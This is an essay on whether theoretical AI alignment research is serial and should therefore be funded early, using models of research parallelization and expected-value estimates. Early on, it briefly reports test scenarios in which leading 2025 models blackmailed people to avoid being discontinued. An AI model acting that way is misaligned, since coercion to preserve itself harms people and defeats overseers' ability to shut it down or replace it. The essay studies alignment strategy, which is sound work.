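# Serial research time as a reason to start theoretical alignment work early

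## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. It gets harder as the systems become more capable. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a comparison with chess, in which a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People who oversee a system more competent than themselves have the same trouble as the novice in spotting its mistakes.

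Researchers work on the problem in two ways. Empirical alignment work consists of experiments on existing AI systems. Researchers test how a system behaves, study its internals, change its training and test again. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In test scenarios, most of the leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike's colleagues made new training examples and tasks to target this kind of behavior, and this behavior almost disappeared in Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onward.

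Theoretical alignment work is research on how to make an AI system pursue intended goals, done mainly through reasoning, definition and proof. One old question concerns self-improvement. If an AI system designs its successor, which designs another, and so on, under what conditions does the last system still have the first one's goals? Tests on current models do not settle this, because someone must first define what a goal is and what it means for two very different systems to share one.

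The argument also depends on the distinction between parallelizable work, which people or machines can divide up and do at the same time, and serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding workers speeds up only parallelizable work. Ten bakers can make ten times as many loaves in a night as one baker, but the first loaf won't be ready any sooner, because someone has to mix the dough and let it rise before baking it.

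Some researchers believe that theoretical alignment work is serial, meaning that each step depends on earlier results, so adding more researchers doesn't make it go faster. If they are right, a funder who waits until the need for theory is obvious cannot make up the lost time by spending more. It may then make sense to fund theory now, even for someone who thinks the world will probably never need it.

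### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back at least to June 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* on the forum LessWrong. FAI stands for Friendly AI, his term at the time for AI that is safe and good for people. He pictured a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought the most likely reason for Friendly AI to lose was the problem's "total serial research depth", meaning the length of the chain of results, each building on the last, needed to reach a strong enough theory of stable self-improvement. A possible second reason was failing to get the right goals into the system at all.

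Yudkowsky thought that unsafe AI requires a much shorter chain of sequential work. Its builders can combine many pieces that separate teams make at the same time, and they gain more from computing power. Economic growth adds people, money and computers to both sides, so it favors the side that can use them in parallel. He concluded that slow growth is probably good news, and wrote that he would rather see the deadline fall in 2055 than in 2035. He acknowledged that a richer world funds more safety research and produces more geniuses to do it, but argued that it also gives more money and more geniuses to AI research in general, which can put them to better use. He did not propose that anyone deliberately slow the economy.

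This whole argument rests on plausibility. Yudkowsky hedged it, and he offered no case from the history of science or measurement of how adding researchers affects either kind of research. Half of it has held up. AI did advance largely through scale, and Anthropic attributes most of the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models, to about 250 times more computation. The other half, that safety depends on a long chain of insights, is still unresolved. Leike's example counts somewhat against it, since nobody needed a theory of goals to stop the blackmail.

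Nate Soares, also of MIRI, distinguished between serial and parallel work within alignment research in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), whereas Yudkowsky had compared safety research with AI development. Soares thinks alignment work is more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, since many people can observe at once. He considers work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds to be serial, and he illustrates with a toy model in which a tenth of the labor determines how long the whole project takes. In early 2025, a LessWrong writer who signs as Ray asked in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* whether safe superintelligence needs 10 to 30 years of serial research.

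Yudkowsky, Soares and Ray were all concerned with the deadline, and none was mainly making a case to funders. Yudkowsky was talking about economic growth, Soares wanted safety-minded researchers to stop speeding AI up, and Ray wanted Anthropic to warn people that a pause of more than a decade might prove necessary. The case for funding theory early also subtracts the start date from the deadline to get the time available, but it focuses on the start date. If the work takes a fixed number of years, people can make time for it by starting sooner as well as by pushing the deadline back.

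### The five premises

Call the shortest calendar time in which a research program can finish, however much anyone spends on it, its minimum duration, or D. Call the calendar time until people need the results the time left, or T. The argument for an early start then has five premises:

1. In some possible futures, experiments alone do not make advanced AI safe, and people need deeper theory.
2. That theory has a minimum duration, and a long one.
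3. Money cannot shorten the work by much.
4. Clear evidence of the need will come when T is already smaller than D.
5. Work begun now will be on the right problem.

If all five hold, a funder who waits for clear evidence has waited too long at any budget, and only an early start can succeed. It may still fail. Let T₀ be the time left today and T₁ the time left when the evidence arrives. An early start changes the outcome only if

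T₁ < D ≤ T₀.

Suppose the deadline is 20 years away today and will be 5 years away when the evidence arrives. A program with a D of 15 years then has to begin within the next five years, at least a decade before the evidence. A 4-year program can wait for the evidence. A 25-year program cannot finish in time even if it starts today, unless someone delays the deadline. None of the five premises establishes that D is no longer than T₀, and someone who believes that D is very long and T₀ is short should probably work toward a pause rather than fund theorists.

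Premise 2 is a claim about both history and alignment. Soares supports it with the examples of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and doubts that anyone gets results like those unless some researcher withdraws for years to rework the concepts. Two celebrated cases are weak evidence about the typical case. It would be fairer to test the premise against how long theoretical work has taken across mathematics, physics and cryptography, and how fast alignment theory has progressed so far.

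Premise 3 goes beyond the definition of D, which says only that no budget can reduce the time below D. It adds that D is close to the time theory normally takes. This could be wrong, since a theory that took thirty years on small grants may have had a D of ten years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the general reason to expect that adding researchers will speed up the work less than proportionally. Doubling labor, machines and land at least doubles the output of goods, because people can repeat what they already do, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one result. Extra researchers help only as far as someone can split the problem into different useful tasks and combine the answers.

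How far serial work can be parallelized varies, and people may be able to change it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a LessWrong discussion thread, aims to collect techniques for this. Records of projects in which firms and governments paid to finish sooner are relevant to premise 3, as is the prospect of AI systems that do research. Running many copies of such a system would help only with parallelizable work. A system that also reasoned faster than people would shorten serial work too, which hiring more people cannot do.

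On premise 4, Soares expects a handful of years at best between the first rudimentary AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability) and the point where it is too late. Others expect less time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets the company's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead over competitors for alignment research, and argues that the lead would be under a month. Forecasts of AI progress are the main evidence on this premise, but it also depends on what a funder accepts as clear evidence. A funder who acts on weak signs has less reason to start before any signs appear, because they will have more of T left than one who waits for a disaster.

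The empirical camp objects most strongly to premise 5. Anthropic warned in 2023 that researchers who theorize without experiments can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. In its example from machine learning, theorists long assumed that local minima, points where training gets stuck short of a good solution, might prevent neural networks from learning. They were then somewhat surprised by adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the resulting loss of value in early work nearsightedness and considers it a reason to delay some work. The natural way to judge how large this loss has been is to look at the record of alignment theory.

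That leaves premise 1, which depends on how far experiments can take the field and on what people mean by "hard".

### Hard-alignment worlds and low credence

A hard-alignment world is a possible future in which empirical methods alone are not enough to make advanced AI safe and people need deeper theory. Researchers have several scales of alignment difficulty, but none has a category that matches this definition exactly.

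Anthropic published the best-known classification of alignment difficulty in 2023. In its optimistic scenarios, techniques that already existed are largely sufficient, and there is very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed. In its pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the right course is not to build very advanced AI. Hard-alignment worlds fit best somewhere between the "medium-hard" end of the intermediate range and what the company called a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world halts AI progress and directs its collective effort to safety research. They don't fit the pessimistic scenarios, because starting theoretical work early doesn't help if no solution exists. Even the closer fit is loose,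 because Anthropic's best bet for medium-hard scenarios was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network and is mostly empirical.

Anthropic does not appear to have revised the division. In July 2026 the statement was still on its website under the original date, with no note of any change. Its researchers have given more recent views of their own, which differ. Leike wrote in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic about alignment, though he still called the problem unsolved for superhuman systems. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve that problem, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*.

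Despite their difference in mood, the two agree that current models are in fairly good shape and that the hard part begins when people can no longer read a system's work and judge it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* found the same division in March 2026, with parts of alignment proving easier than researchers had feared and the hardest part untouched. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but that their alignment is not improving as fast as the stakes are rising. So the good results of 2025 and 2026 lower the probability of a hard-alignment world only somewhat, because they come from conditions under which everyone expected experiments to work.

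Opinions like Hubinger's do not establish premise 1 either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah on which alignment might turn out to be as difficult as the steam engine, the Apollo program or P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is very possible and is somewhat skeptical of the P versus NP level, though he allows that the truth could be close to it. Apollo was a huge engineering project that many people worked on at once, so only the P versus NP end of the scale looks much like a hard-alignment world. Hubinger's list of what to do also consists almost entirely of experimental programs, such as deliberately training small misaligned models to study them. Someone can therefore believe that alignment is very hard, and that people should start on the hard parts now, without believing that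 it needs long serial theory.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The argument is aimed at people with a low credence in a hard-alignment world, who would bet against it but don't rule it out. Ray considers it vaguely reasonable to go as low as 15 percent on a related claim, that alignment is hard in a way that requires a pause of 10 to 30 years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told him 5 percent, and later 2 to 5 percent. Hatfield-Dodds added that he might go much higher on a different claim, that the problem takes years of serial research with stronger models than existed at the time. If the serial work can't begin until those models exist, a long D is not a reason to start early.

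These credences also cover only part of the argument. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 10 percent, and each of the other four 50 percent given the ones before it, ends up at about 0.6 percent for the whole argument. These numbers are invented for illustration, but anyone who treats a credence in hard alignment as the probability that early funding pays off is overstating the case, possibly by an order of magnitude.

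### Neglect and cheapness are separate arguments

People who favor theory often add that it is neglected. Soares says this of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are, and thinks it deserves far more effort. A field is neglected if few people work on it today, and the usual inference is that the next researcher will achieve more there than in a crowded field. But a funder can't tell from neglect alone when the work needs to start, because a neglected field whose work is parallelizable can stay neglected for another ten years and then absorb a thousand researchers at once.

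Others point out that theory is cheap, since a theorist needs a salary and a whiteboard, while an experimenter may need a large computing cluster. The serial argument doesn't depend on this and would apply equally if theory were expensive. Low cost makes it easier to accept a bet on theory, even with low confidence that it will pay off, but it doesn't make the bet urgent, because cheap work that people can do quickly will still be cheap later.

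The three arguments can conflict. If money cannot speed up theoretical work in a late rush, it cannot speed it up much today either, and the hundredth theorist hired this year will add far less than the first few. Taken alone, the serial argument supports a small effort that begins early and continues without a break. Someone who wants a large expansion of theory now has to rely on the argument from neglect and assume that much of the work can be done in parallel.

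## Why extra researchers may not shorten theoretical work

Soares wrote his July 2022 post for people who justify their work on making AI more capable by the alignment progress it brings. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 5-year pieces that can all be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years. (More realistically, he says, it would take 1,800 people 10 years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The remaining 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces. Four people can work on these in parallel, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

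So the project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, people can finish in time if they start all four long pieces within the first year. They can't if AGI is 24 years away, even if the other 900 person-years of work are already done on the first day. A researcher who does all of the parallelizable work but brings AGI forward from 26 years away to 24 therefore causes a project that could have succeeded to fail. A funder who lets two years pass before anyone starts the long pieces has the same effect.

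In the model, employing more than 40 people also does not shorten the project. Forty can finish it in 25 years, with four taking the long pieces and each of the other 36 doing five short ones in a row.

These numbers are illustrative. Soares gives no source for them and says his real view is more complex, though 25 years seems fast to him for the kind of work he has in mind. If the long pieces took 10 years instead of 25, a project with 26 years left could lose two or even ten of those years and still finish. The model shows what follows if alignment has a long serial part, but it provides no evidence that it does.

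### The general formula

Computer scientists call the general relationship Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies it to people working with AI, gives it as a limit on speedup that depends on the serial fraction of the work. In years, it is

time = S + P / N

where S is the serial part in years, P is the parallelizable part in person-years and N is the number of researchers. The formula treats the two parts as done one after the other. In Soares's model they overlap, so his project finishes somewhat sooner, but in both cases no number of researchers gets the time below S.

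Take a project with 900 person-years of parallelizable work, and suppose that the serial part is either 25 years or 5:

| Researchers | Years to finish, 25 of them serial | Years to finish, 5 of them serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 95 |
| 100 | 34 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 25.9 | 5.9 |

The first 90 extra researchers save 81 years. The next 900 save about 8 years, and all later hires combined save less than one year.

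Hiring more researchers later can make up for a delay of at most P/N, the time an early team of N researchers would have spent on P researcher-years of parallelizable work. Suppose a project needs 25 years of serial work and 900 researcher-years of parallelizable work. If a funder hires 100 researchers today, the project finishes in year 34, so the limit is 9 years. If the funder waits 5 years and then hires 1,000, the project finishes earlier, in year 30.9. If the funder waits 10 years and hires 1,000, it finishes in year 35.9, and even an unlimited budget couldn't finish it before year 35.

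This supports the serial argument less when the field is small. If the early team has 10 people, P/N is 90 years, and a funder with a large budget could wait for decades and still finish before them. So the premise that money cannot shorten theoretical work by much requires the serial part to be long compared with the time a small team would spend on everything else.

The formula also overestimates the benefit of large teams, because it omits the overhead of splitting the parallelizable part among people. According to Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size.

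### The researcher who would rather wait

Soares's post includes an invented dialogue that he says is based on a true story. In it, a capabilities researcher tells him that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study. The researcher says that helping to build one, and being willing to pause at the brink, makes alignment work easier.

Soares replies that there will be little time left at the brink. Several groups will probably make the same discoveries at once, labs will have published most of the key insights before they think of secrecy, computer security is generally terrible, and excited people will talk themselves into going ahead. The researcher grants that few calendar years may be left, but expects many more researcher-years. The best minds will want to work on the problem once a misaligned system is in front of them, people will take it more seriously,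 and there will be money in solving it. Soares doubts this too, but says that even if it were true, it would not be enough, because the researcher's argument assumes that alignment needs little serial work.

His last point is arithmetically correct. A thousand people working for 5 years would provide 5,000 person-years, five times what his toy project needs, but they would still finish none of the long pieces.

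He doesn't really answer the researcher's opening point. Some steps in the chain might require an advanced system to study, as Hatfield-Dodds's remark about stronger models suggests. If 15 of the 25 serial years do, an early start can complete at most 10 years of the chain. The other 15 must come after the system appears, but Soares expects a handful of years at best by that point. Early theory would then help only if combined with a long pause.

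### What could make theory serial

Theory might be slow for three different reasons, and money does not affect them equally.

One reason is logical dependence. If the proof of a theorem uses a lemma, somebody has to prove the lemma first. This is the most obvious reason work has to be done in sequence, and probably the easiest to speed up with money. People can assume the lemma and work on the theorem in the meantime, though they may waste effort if the lemma turns out to be false. Many people can also look for the lemma at once, which helps if finding it is partly luck.

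In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) calculated how much adding researchers could help in a deliberately simple model. N researchers climb the same ladder of results. Each acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and either innovates, which moves them up one rung, or assimilates, which means copying a colleague who is higher up. In the best-informed version, everyone knows who is in front, and the leaders innovate while everyone else assimilates.

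When someone reaches a new rung, they are alone there. Each act by someone behind adds one more person to the front, and when n of the N researchers are at the front, the chance that the next act moves it forward is n/N. The front therefore typically advances after on the order of √N acts. The community performs N acts per unit of time, so its speed also grows with √N, and for large N it is close to √(2N/π). A hundred researchers climb about 8 times as fast as one, and ten thousand about 80 times as fast. No other arrangement in this family of models is faster.

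This problem is fully serial, since each step depends on the one before, yet extra people help a good deal. Nunn and colleagues assume that any step can happen quickly if somebody gets lucky, and more people can shorten the wait for that luck. In Soares's model, a step takes 25 years because it requires 25 years of thinking, which more people can't shorten. The disagreement about late money is therefore partly about why a step takes so long.

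Researchers also need to know whose ideas are furthest ahead. In the low-information version of the model, they split their time between innovation and assimilation in a fixed proportion and copy from colleagues picked at random. Progress then has a maximum speed, however large the community is. With the best split of time, the formula gives a maximum of about 1.44 rungs per unit of time, compared with 1 for a single person who only innovates. A field might therefore gain very little from growing if nobody in it can tell whose ideas are ahead. That seems a fair worry about alignment theory, which has no agreed measure of progress.

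Theoretical work can also require one person to spend years rebuilding their concepts, as in the withdrawal of a handful of years that Soares associates with general relativity. Two people can't each do half of this, because the new way of seeing the problem has to fit together in one person's head, at least at first.

Money can still shorten the work somewhat. Suggestions on LessWrong include paying for a researcher's cooking and gardening, and keeping experts on call to save the researcher from searching the literature. Someone who spends 60 percent of their working hours on the problem could go at most 1.67 times as fast if freed from everything else, which would cut five years to three. Soares guesses that good support and a few collaborators could make a leading researcher about twice as fast. That speedup is worth having, but a funder can get it only once. In any case, a few years is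 far less than 25, and a field that needed only one such retreat could probably wait a while before starting.

The third reason explains why the work could take decades. Soares believes that technical fields often develop around framings that are subtly wrong. In the worst case, he says, the people who helped build the framing can't see past it. A new generation then has to learn the half-right version, so that its members have enough technique to understand what is still confusing and are young enough to find another approach. If alignment has to go through this process three times, it will take more than five years regardless of funding.

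Money might speed up parts of a generation, but nobody has shown that it can shorten the time needed to discover a framing's flaws. Training a doctoral student takes about five years, so three cohorts might fit into 15 years if each starts as soon as the last one finishes. A funder could also recruit able people from neighboring fields who have no attachment to the current framing, or pay for rival framings from the beginning so that a replacement exists when one fails. But someone still has to develop a framing quite far before its flaws become visible, and students cannot learn from its failure until then.

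The strength of the serial argument depends heavily on this last mechanism, which is also the least supported. Soares hedges it and bases it on his own reading of the history of mathematics and physics. D could easily be decades if alignment theory needs several changes of framing. It is probably much shorter if the theory needs a long chain of results within a framing that is already roughly right, and in that case late money would make up for a good part of a delay.

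### Running many attempts at once

Extra researchers can also be used to try more things. In a second post, Soares complains that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with their own vision tends to set off in a new direction, which doesn't speed up the others. He has tried several ways of getting such people to lead research in a common direction, and failed. In another of his toy models, every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of work along its own path, so adding visionaries can't produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first one began.

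One reply to Soares replaces the fixed 30 years with a random time that averages 30 years and could end at any moment (an exponential distribution). On that assumption, the first of n independent attempts succeeds after 30/n years on average, which is as fast as n people working together perfectly, so the researchers' inability to combine their efforts causes no delay.

The truth is presumably in between. Suppose every attempt needs at least 20 years, plus a random wait that averages 10. One attempt then takes 30 years on average. With ten parallel attempts, the first success comes after 21 years on average, and with a hundred, after 20.1, because extra attempts shorten only the wait. This is the S + P/N formula again, with the minimum length of an attempt as S and the average wait as P.

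Extra researchers do more to raise the chance of success than to shorten the work, because they can try more approaches. If each approach has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent with 20 independent approaches and 92 percent with 50. Each approach still takes as long as it would alone. These figures rely on the strong assumption that the approaches are independent. If there is a 50 percent chance that they all share a fatal mistake, the chance of success can't exceed 50 percent, however many are tried.

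Economists have made a general case for parallel attempts. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled how many competing projects the US Air Force should run. The study was part of work at the research institute RAND, which had concluded that running projects in parallel may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, assumed many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, and showed under a range of assumptions that a suitable schedule reduces the expected time to completion. Running approaches together saves time because the sponsor doesn't have to wait for one to fail before trying the next.

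Neither model was about theory, but theoretical alignment work looks a lot like the early, cheap stage that RAND had in mind. This gives a funder a reason to back more theorists than the serial argument alone would support, as long as their approaches really differ, and to back them early. Funding a hundred approaches won't help if each needs 20 years and only 15 are left.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort

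The formula S + P/N treats the serial part as fixed. Economists who model technological progress usually make the opposite simplification and have no fixed part at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a typical equation:

growth rate of technology = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress at a given moment. With λ at 3/4, the value used there, adding researchers has diminishing returns but can raise the rate of progress without limit. Ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make progress 178 times as fast.

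In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that at any given time there must be a limit to how much extra researchers can speed up progress. He gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but until they have one, more engineers won't remove the need for those rounds.

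He therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together. Effective research is limited by the scarcer of the two:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

Unlike Soares's 25 years, this ceiling can rise. Trammell is mainly interested in what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves and the supply of research effort explodes, and he distinguishes three cases:

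- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the conventional models are right and progress accelerates as they predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't go on accelerating.

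Nobody knows which case holds. It depends on a parameter whose value, he writes, is an important empirical question and "one that has barely been studied." He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, adds a historical test. People could have found past improvements to an algorithm at the same time if the improvements work independently of one another, but probably had to find them in sequence if they help a lot only in combination.

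Either test would be informative in engineering, where a score measures how far each group got. The tests would be harder to run on alignment theory, because people would first have to agree on what counts as progress.

Trammell's model supports Soares's general point that a sudden increase in funding can hit a ceiling. But Trammell also thinks that, historically, a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. If that applies to alignment theory, a field this small is probably still below its ceiling, and more researchers would help today.

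The model also suggests that some theoretical work has value beyond its own results. While researchers are still asking how anyone could align a system even in principle, they can't divide the work very well. Once somebody has turned the question into precise problems, many people can take one each. Early work that formalized the question would therefore make theory easier to parallelize and money spent later more useful. This reason for starting early differs from the one Soares gives because it holds even if most of the work turns out to be parallelizable.

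Empirical work is also partly serial. Trammell points out that training runs consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment faster.

### Grace's reply about growth

In 2013, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputed Yudkowsky's argument that economic growth hurts serial projects. She accepted his other assumptions but thought growth helps such projects. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do work that would otherwise have passed through several in succession, each starting again from ignorance. She argued that growth is more like speeding up the people than speeding up the clock. Even self-driving cars and better coffee lids give a researcher more time to think.

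Grace acknowledges that her reply fails if growth speeds up many things but not the important ones, such as people's ability to think and prepare. Having fewer chores helps a theorist only up to a limit, as with the researcher who already spends 60 percent of their hours on the problem. Beyond that, growth has to improve thinking itself, for instance through better software or AI assistants.

Statistics on research productivity are an imperfect test of Grace's view, though they seem to count against it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that productivity per researcher typically declines as fields mature, and that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, has taken many more researchers and much more money. But researchers may do more work than their predecessors and still produce fewer results, because the remaining problems are harder. Nunn and colleagues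 suggest that people in a larger community also have to spend more of their time catching up with one another. That counts against Grace only where growth brings more researchers as well as more productive ones. She assumed that growth wouldn't obviously bring more researchers to AI, but she was wrong, since the field has grown enormously since 2013.

A bigger problem with Grace's reply is that growth may also bring the deadline closer. Suppose a chain of results takes 25 years at today's speed and AGI is 24 years away. If growth makes the theorist 10 percent faster, the chain takes 22.7 years and the project succeeds. But if growth also speeds up AI development by 10 percent, AGI arrives in 21.8 years and the project fails, as it would have without growth. Grace's conclusion holds only if growth speeds up theorists more than it speeds up AI development.

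Her point about handovers still holds. A researcher who takes over from another has to relearn what the first one knew, and in serial work nobody else can make progress on that step in the meantime. If each newcomer needs three years to catch up, a 25-year chain with four handovers takes 37 years. A funder who cares about serial time would do better to pay a few people for fifteen years than a series of people for three years each, at the same total cost.

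## When an early start is worth paying for at low credence

Let d be the number of years by which a funder would otherwise put off a theory program. A program that begins today finishes in time if D ≤ T, and one that begins after the delay only if D + d ≤ T. The condition for an early start to change the outcome then becomes

D ≤ T < D + d

If the work needs 15 years and the funder would otherwise wait 10, an early start matters only when the deadline falls between 15 and 25 years from now. If the deadline is sooner, even work started now would finish too late, and if it is later, the work would finish in time despite the wait.

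Delaying a D-year program by d years matters only if the deadline falls between D and D + d years from now. That interval is d years wide however long the work takes, and a longer D only moves it further into the future. The risk from waiting also grows gradually with the length of the delay. A funder who puts off a 15-year program by one year loses only if the deadline comes between 15 and 16 years from now, so "now or never" is a fair description only for someone who would otherwise wait a long time.

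The condition assumes that both programs run as fast as possible. If the early team is too small for the parallelizable part, a large late team can overtake it. The funder gets the full benefit of an early start by having a small team do the serial part and then paying for a large team to do the rest.

### The expected gain

The gain from an early start, measured as an increase in the chance that advanced AI turns out safe, is roughly

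credence that theory is needed × chance that the work is on the right problem × probability that D ≤ T < D + d

where each factor assumes that the ones before it hold. With 5 percent, 10 percent and 8 percent, the gain is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. These numbers are only an illustration. The last factor does the work of three of the argument's premises, the ones about long duration, the weakness of money and late evidence. The product is also generous to theory, because it assumes that a finished theory is correct and that AI developers use it.

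A simple case shows where a figure like 8 percent could come from. Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and that the funder would otherwise wait 10 years. The probability of the interval is then:

| Minimum duration | Median deadline 5 years away | Median deadline 10 years away | Median deadline 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 38% | 35% | 25% |
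| 15 years | 9% | 18% | 17% |
| 25 years | 2% | 9% | 12% |

So 8 percent is about right for a 25-year program if the median deadline is 10 years away, but more than three times too high if the median is 5 years away. Real forecasts don't have this simple shape, and historical estimates of D are at least as uncertain as the forecasts.

An early start that raises the chance of a good outcome by 4 in 10,000 should be compared with other ways to spend the money on AI safety. The stakes are the same either way, so the comparison depends on how much each option improves the odds per dollar. Suppose the funder would pay 20 theorists $200,000 a year each during the ten years of the delay. That commits $40 million before any clear evidence arrives, for an improvement of 1 in 100,000 per million dollars. To do better with the same $40 million, an alternative that helps in only half of all possible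 futures must raise the chance of a good outcome in those futures by more than 8 in 10,000.

Someone with a credence of 5 percent can therefore reasonably fund theory or decline to. People may disagree more about another factor than about this credence. Raising the credence from 5 to 10 percent doubles the gain, but so does raising the chance of being on the right problem from 10 to 20 percent, and it's hard to see how anyone today could tell whether that chance is 10 or 20 percent.

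### Ord's case for leaving specific research until later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014), which covers threats to humanity's survival in general, discusses that factor most fully. Ord imagines someone spending a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It may later become clear that AI was not the biggest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She couldn't be blamed for not knowing, but she would have achieved more by waiting until the threat was closer and she could see it more clearly. Because of this nearsightedness, Ord favors later work, other things being equal.

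Ord gives four reasons to do some work early. Course setting is worth more the sooner it happens, because people then spend less time heading the wrong way. Early self-improvement, such as education, leaves more years to use the new skills. Growth compounds, and Ord thinks an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The last reason is serial depth, which he compares to building a skyscraper story by story.

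Ord was least certain about serial depth. He agreed that it would be foolish to save all research labor for the final year. But he couldn't tell how many years ahead people need to start, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how the benefit of starting early compared with the loss from working on the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Where he favored early technical research, it was mostly for its side effects, such as learning whether a risk is credible or winning the attention of academics.

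Discounting early work to a tenth of the value of later work can outweigh the serial argument. Suppose a funder can pay for the program only once, either now or in ten years. An early program finishes if T ≥ D and a late one if T ≥ D + d. With the constant yearly chance used in the table, the late program's chance of finishing is a fixed fraction of the early one's, whatever D is. That fraction is a half if the median deadline is 10 years away and a quarter if it is 5. Both fractions are larger than a tenth, so the funder should wait in either case. Starting now is better only if the median deadline is less than about 3 years away, and a long program would then have almost no chance of finishing.

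The discount is smaller here for two reasons. First, when Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away. Many current forecasts are much shorter, and people should be able to understand a threat better from ten years away than from thirty. Second, researchers in a long program don't do all their work at the start, so they can change direction as they learn. This helps less when the work is serial, since a mistake in an early step can spoil the steps built on it.

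An early start is also worth more if its results stay useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when an AI developer should pause to do safety research, finds that waiting is better only if both stronger AI models make the research more productive and knowledge gained early has lost its value by the time developers need it. The paper covers the months around a rapid advance in AI rather than decades of theory, but the second condition seems relevant here. A theorem about goals in general should stay useful longer than a measurement of one model's behavior, if the theorem is about the right thing.

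### Near and distant deadlines

Ord's advice assumed a distant deadline. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that people should do more direct research early because they don't know the deadline. Only people working today can address risks that arrive soon, while many others will have the chance to work on those that arrive late.

He compares an AI-soon problem, S, in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with an AI-later problem, L, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Nobody knows how hard either is, even to within a factor of ten. Under that much uncertainty, he expects the chance of success to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent. Going from $1 million to $10 million then helps as much as going from $10 million to $100 million, and one extra dollar helps in proportion to 1/r, where r is everything people will spend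 on the problem before the deadline. If p is the probability of facing a problem and n is how relevant today's work on it will turn out to be, the value v of a little extra work compares as follows:

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

With the median inputs, AI-soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI-later, but today's work on AI-soon was 1.5 times as relevant, and AI-later would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so direct work on the AI-soon problem came out about three times as valuable as work on AI-later, despite its lower probability.

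This calculation assumes that work today has no influence on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially and that all the growth comes from work already done. If someone raises the total so far by 1 percent, it then stays 1 percent higher up to the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. What matters is how small the total h is today, because a small total is easy to raise by 1 percent:

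v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

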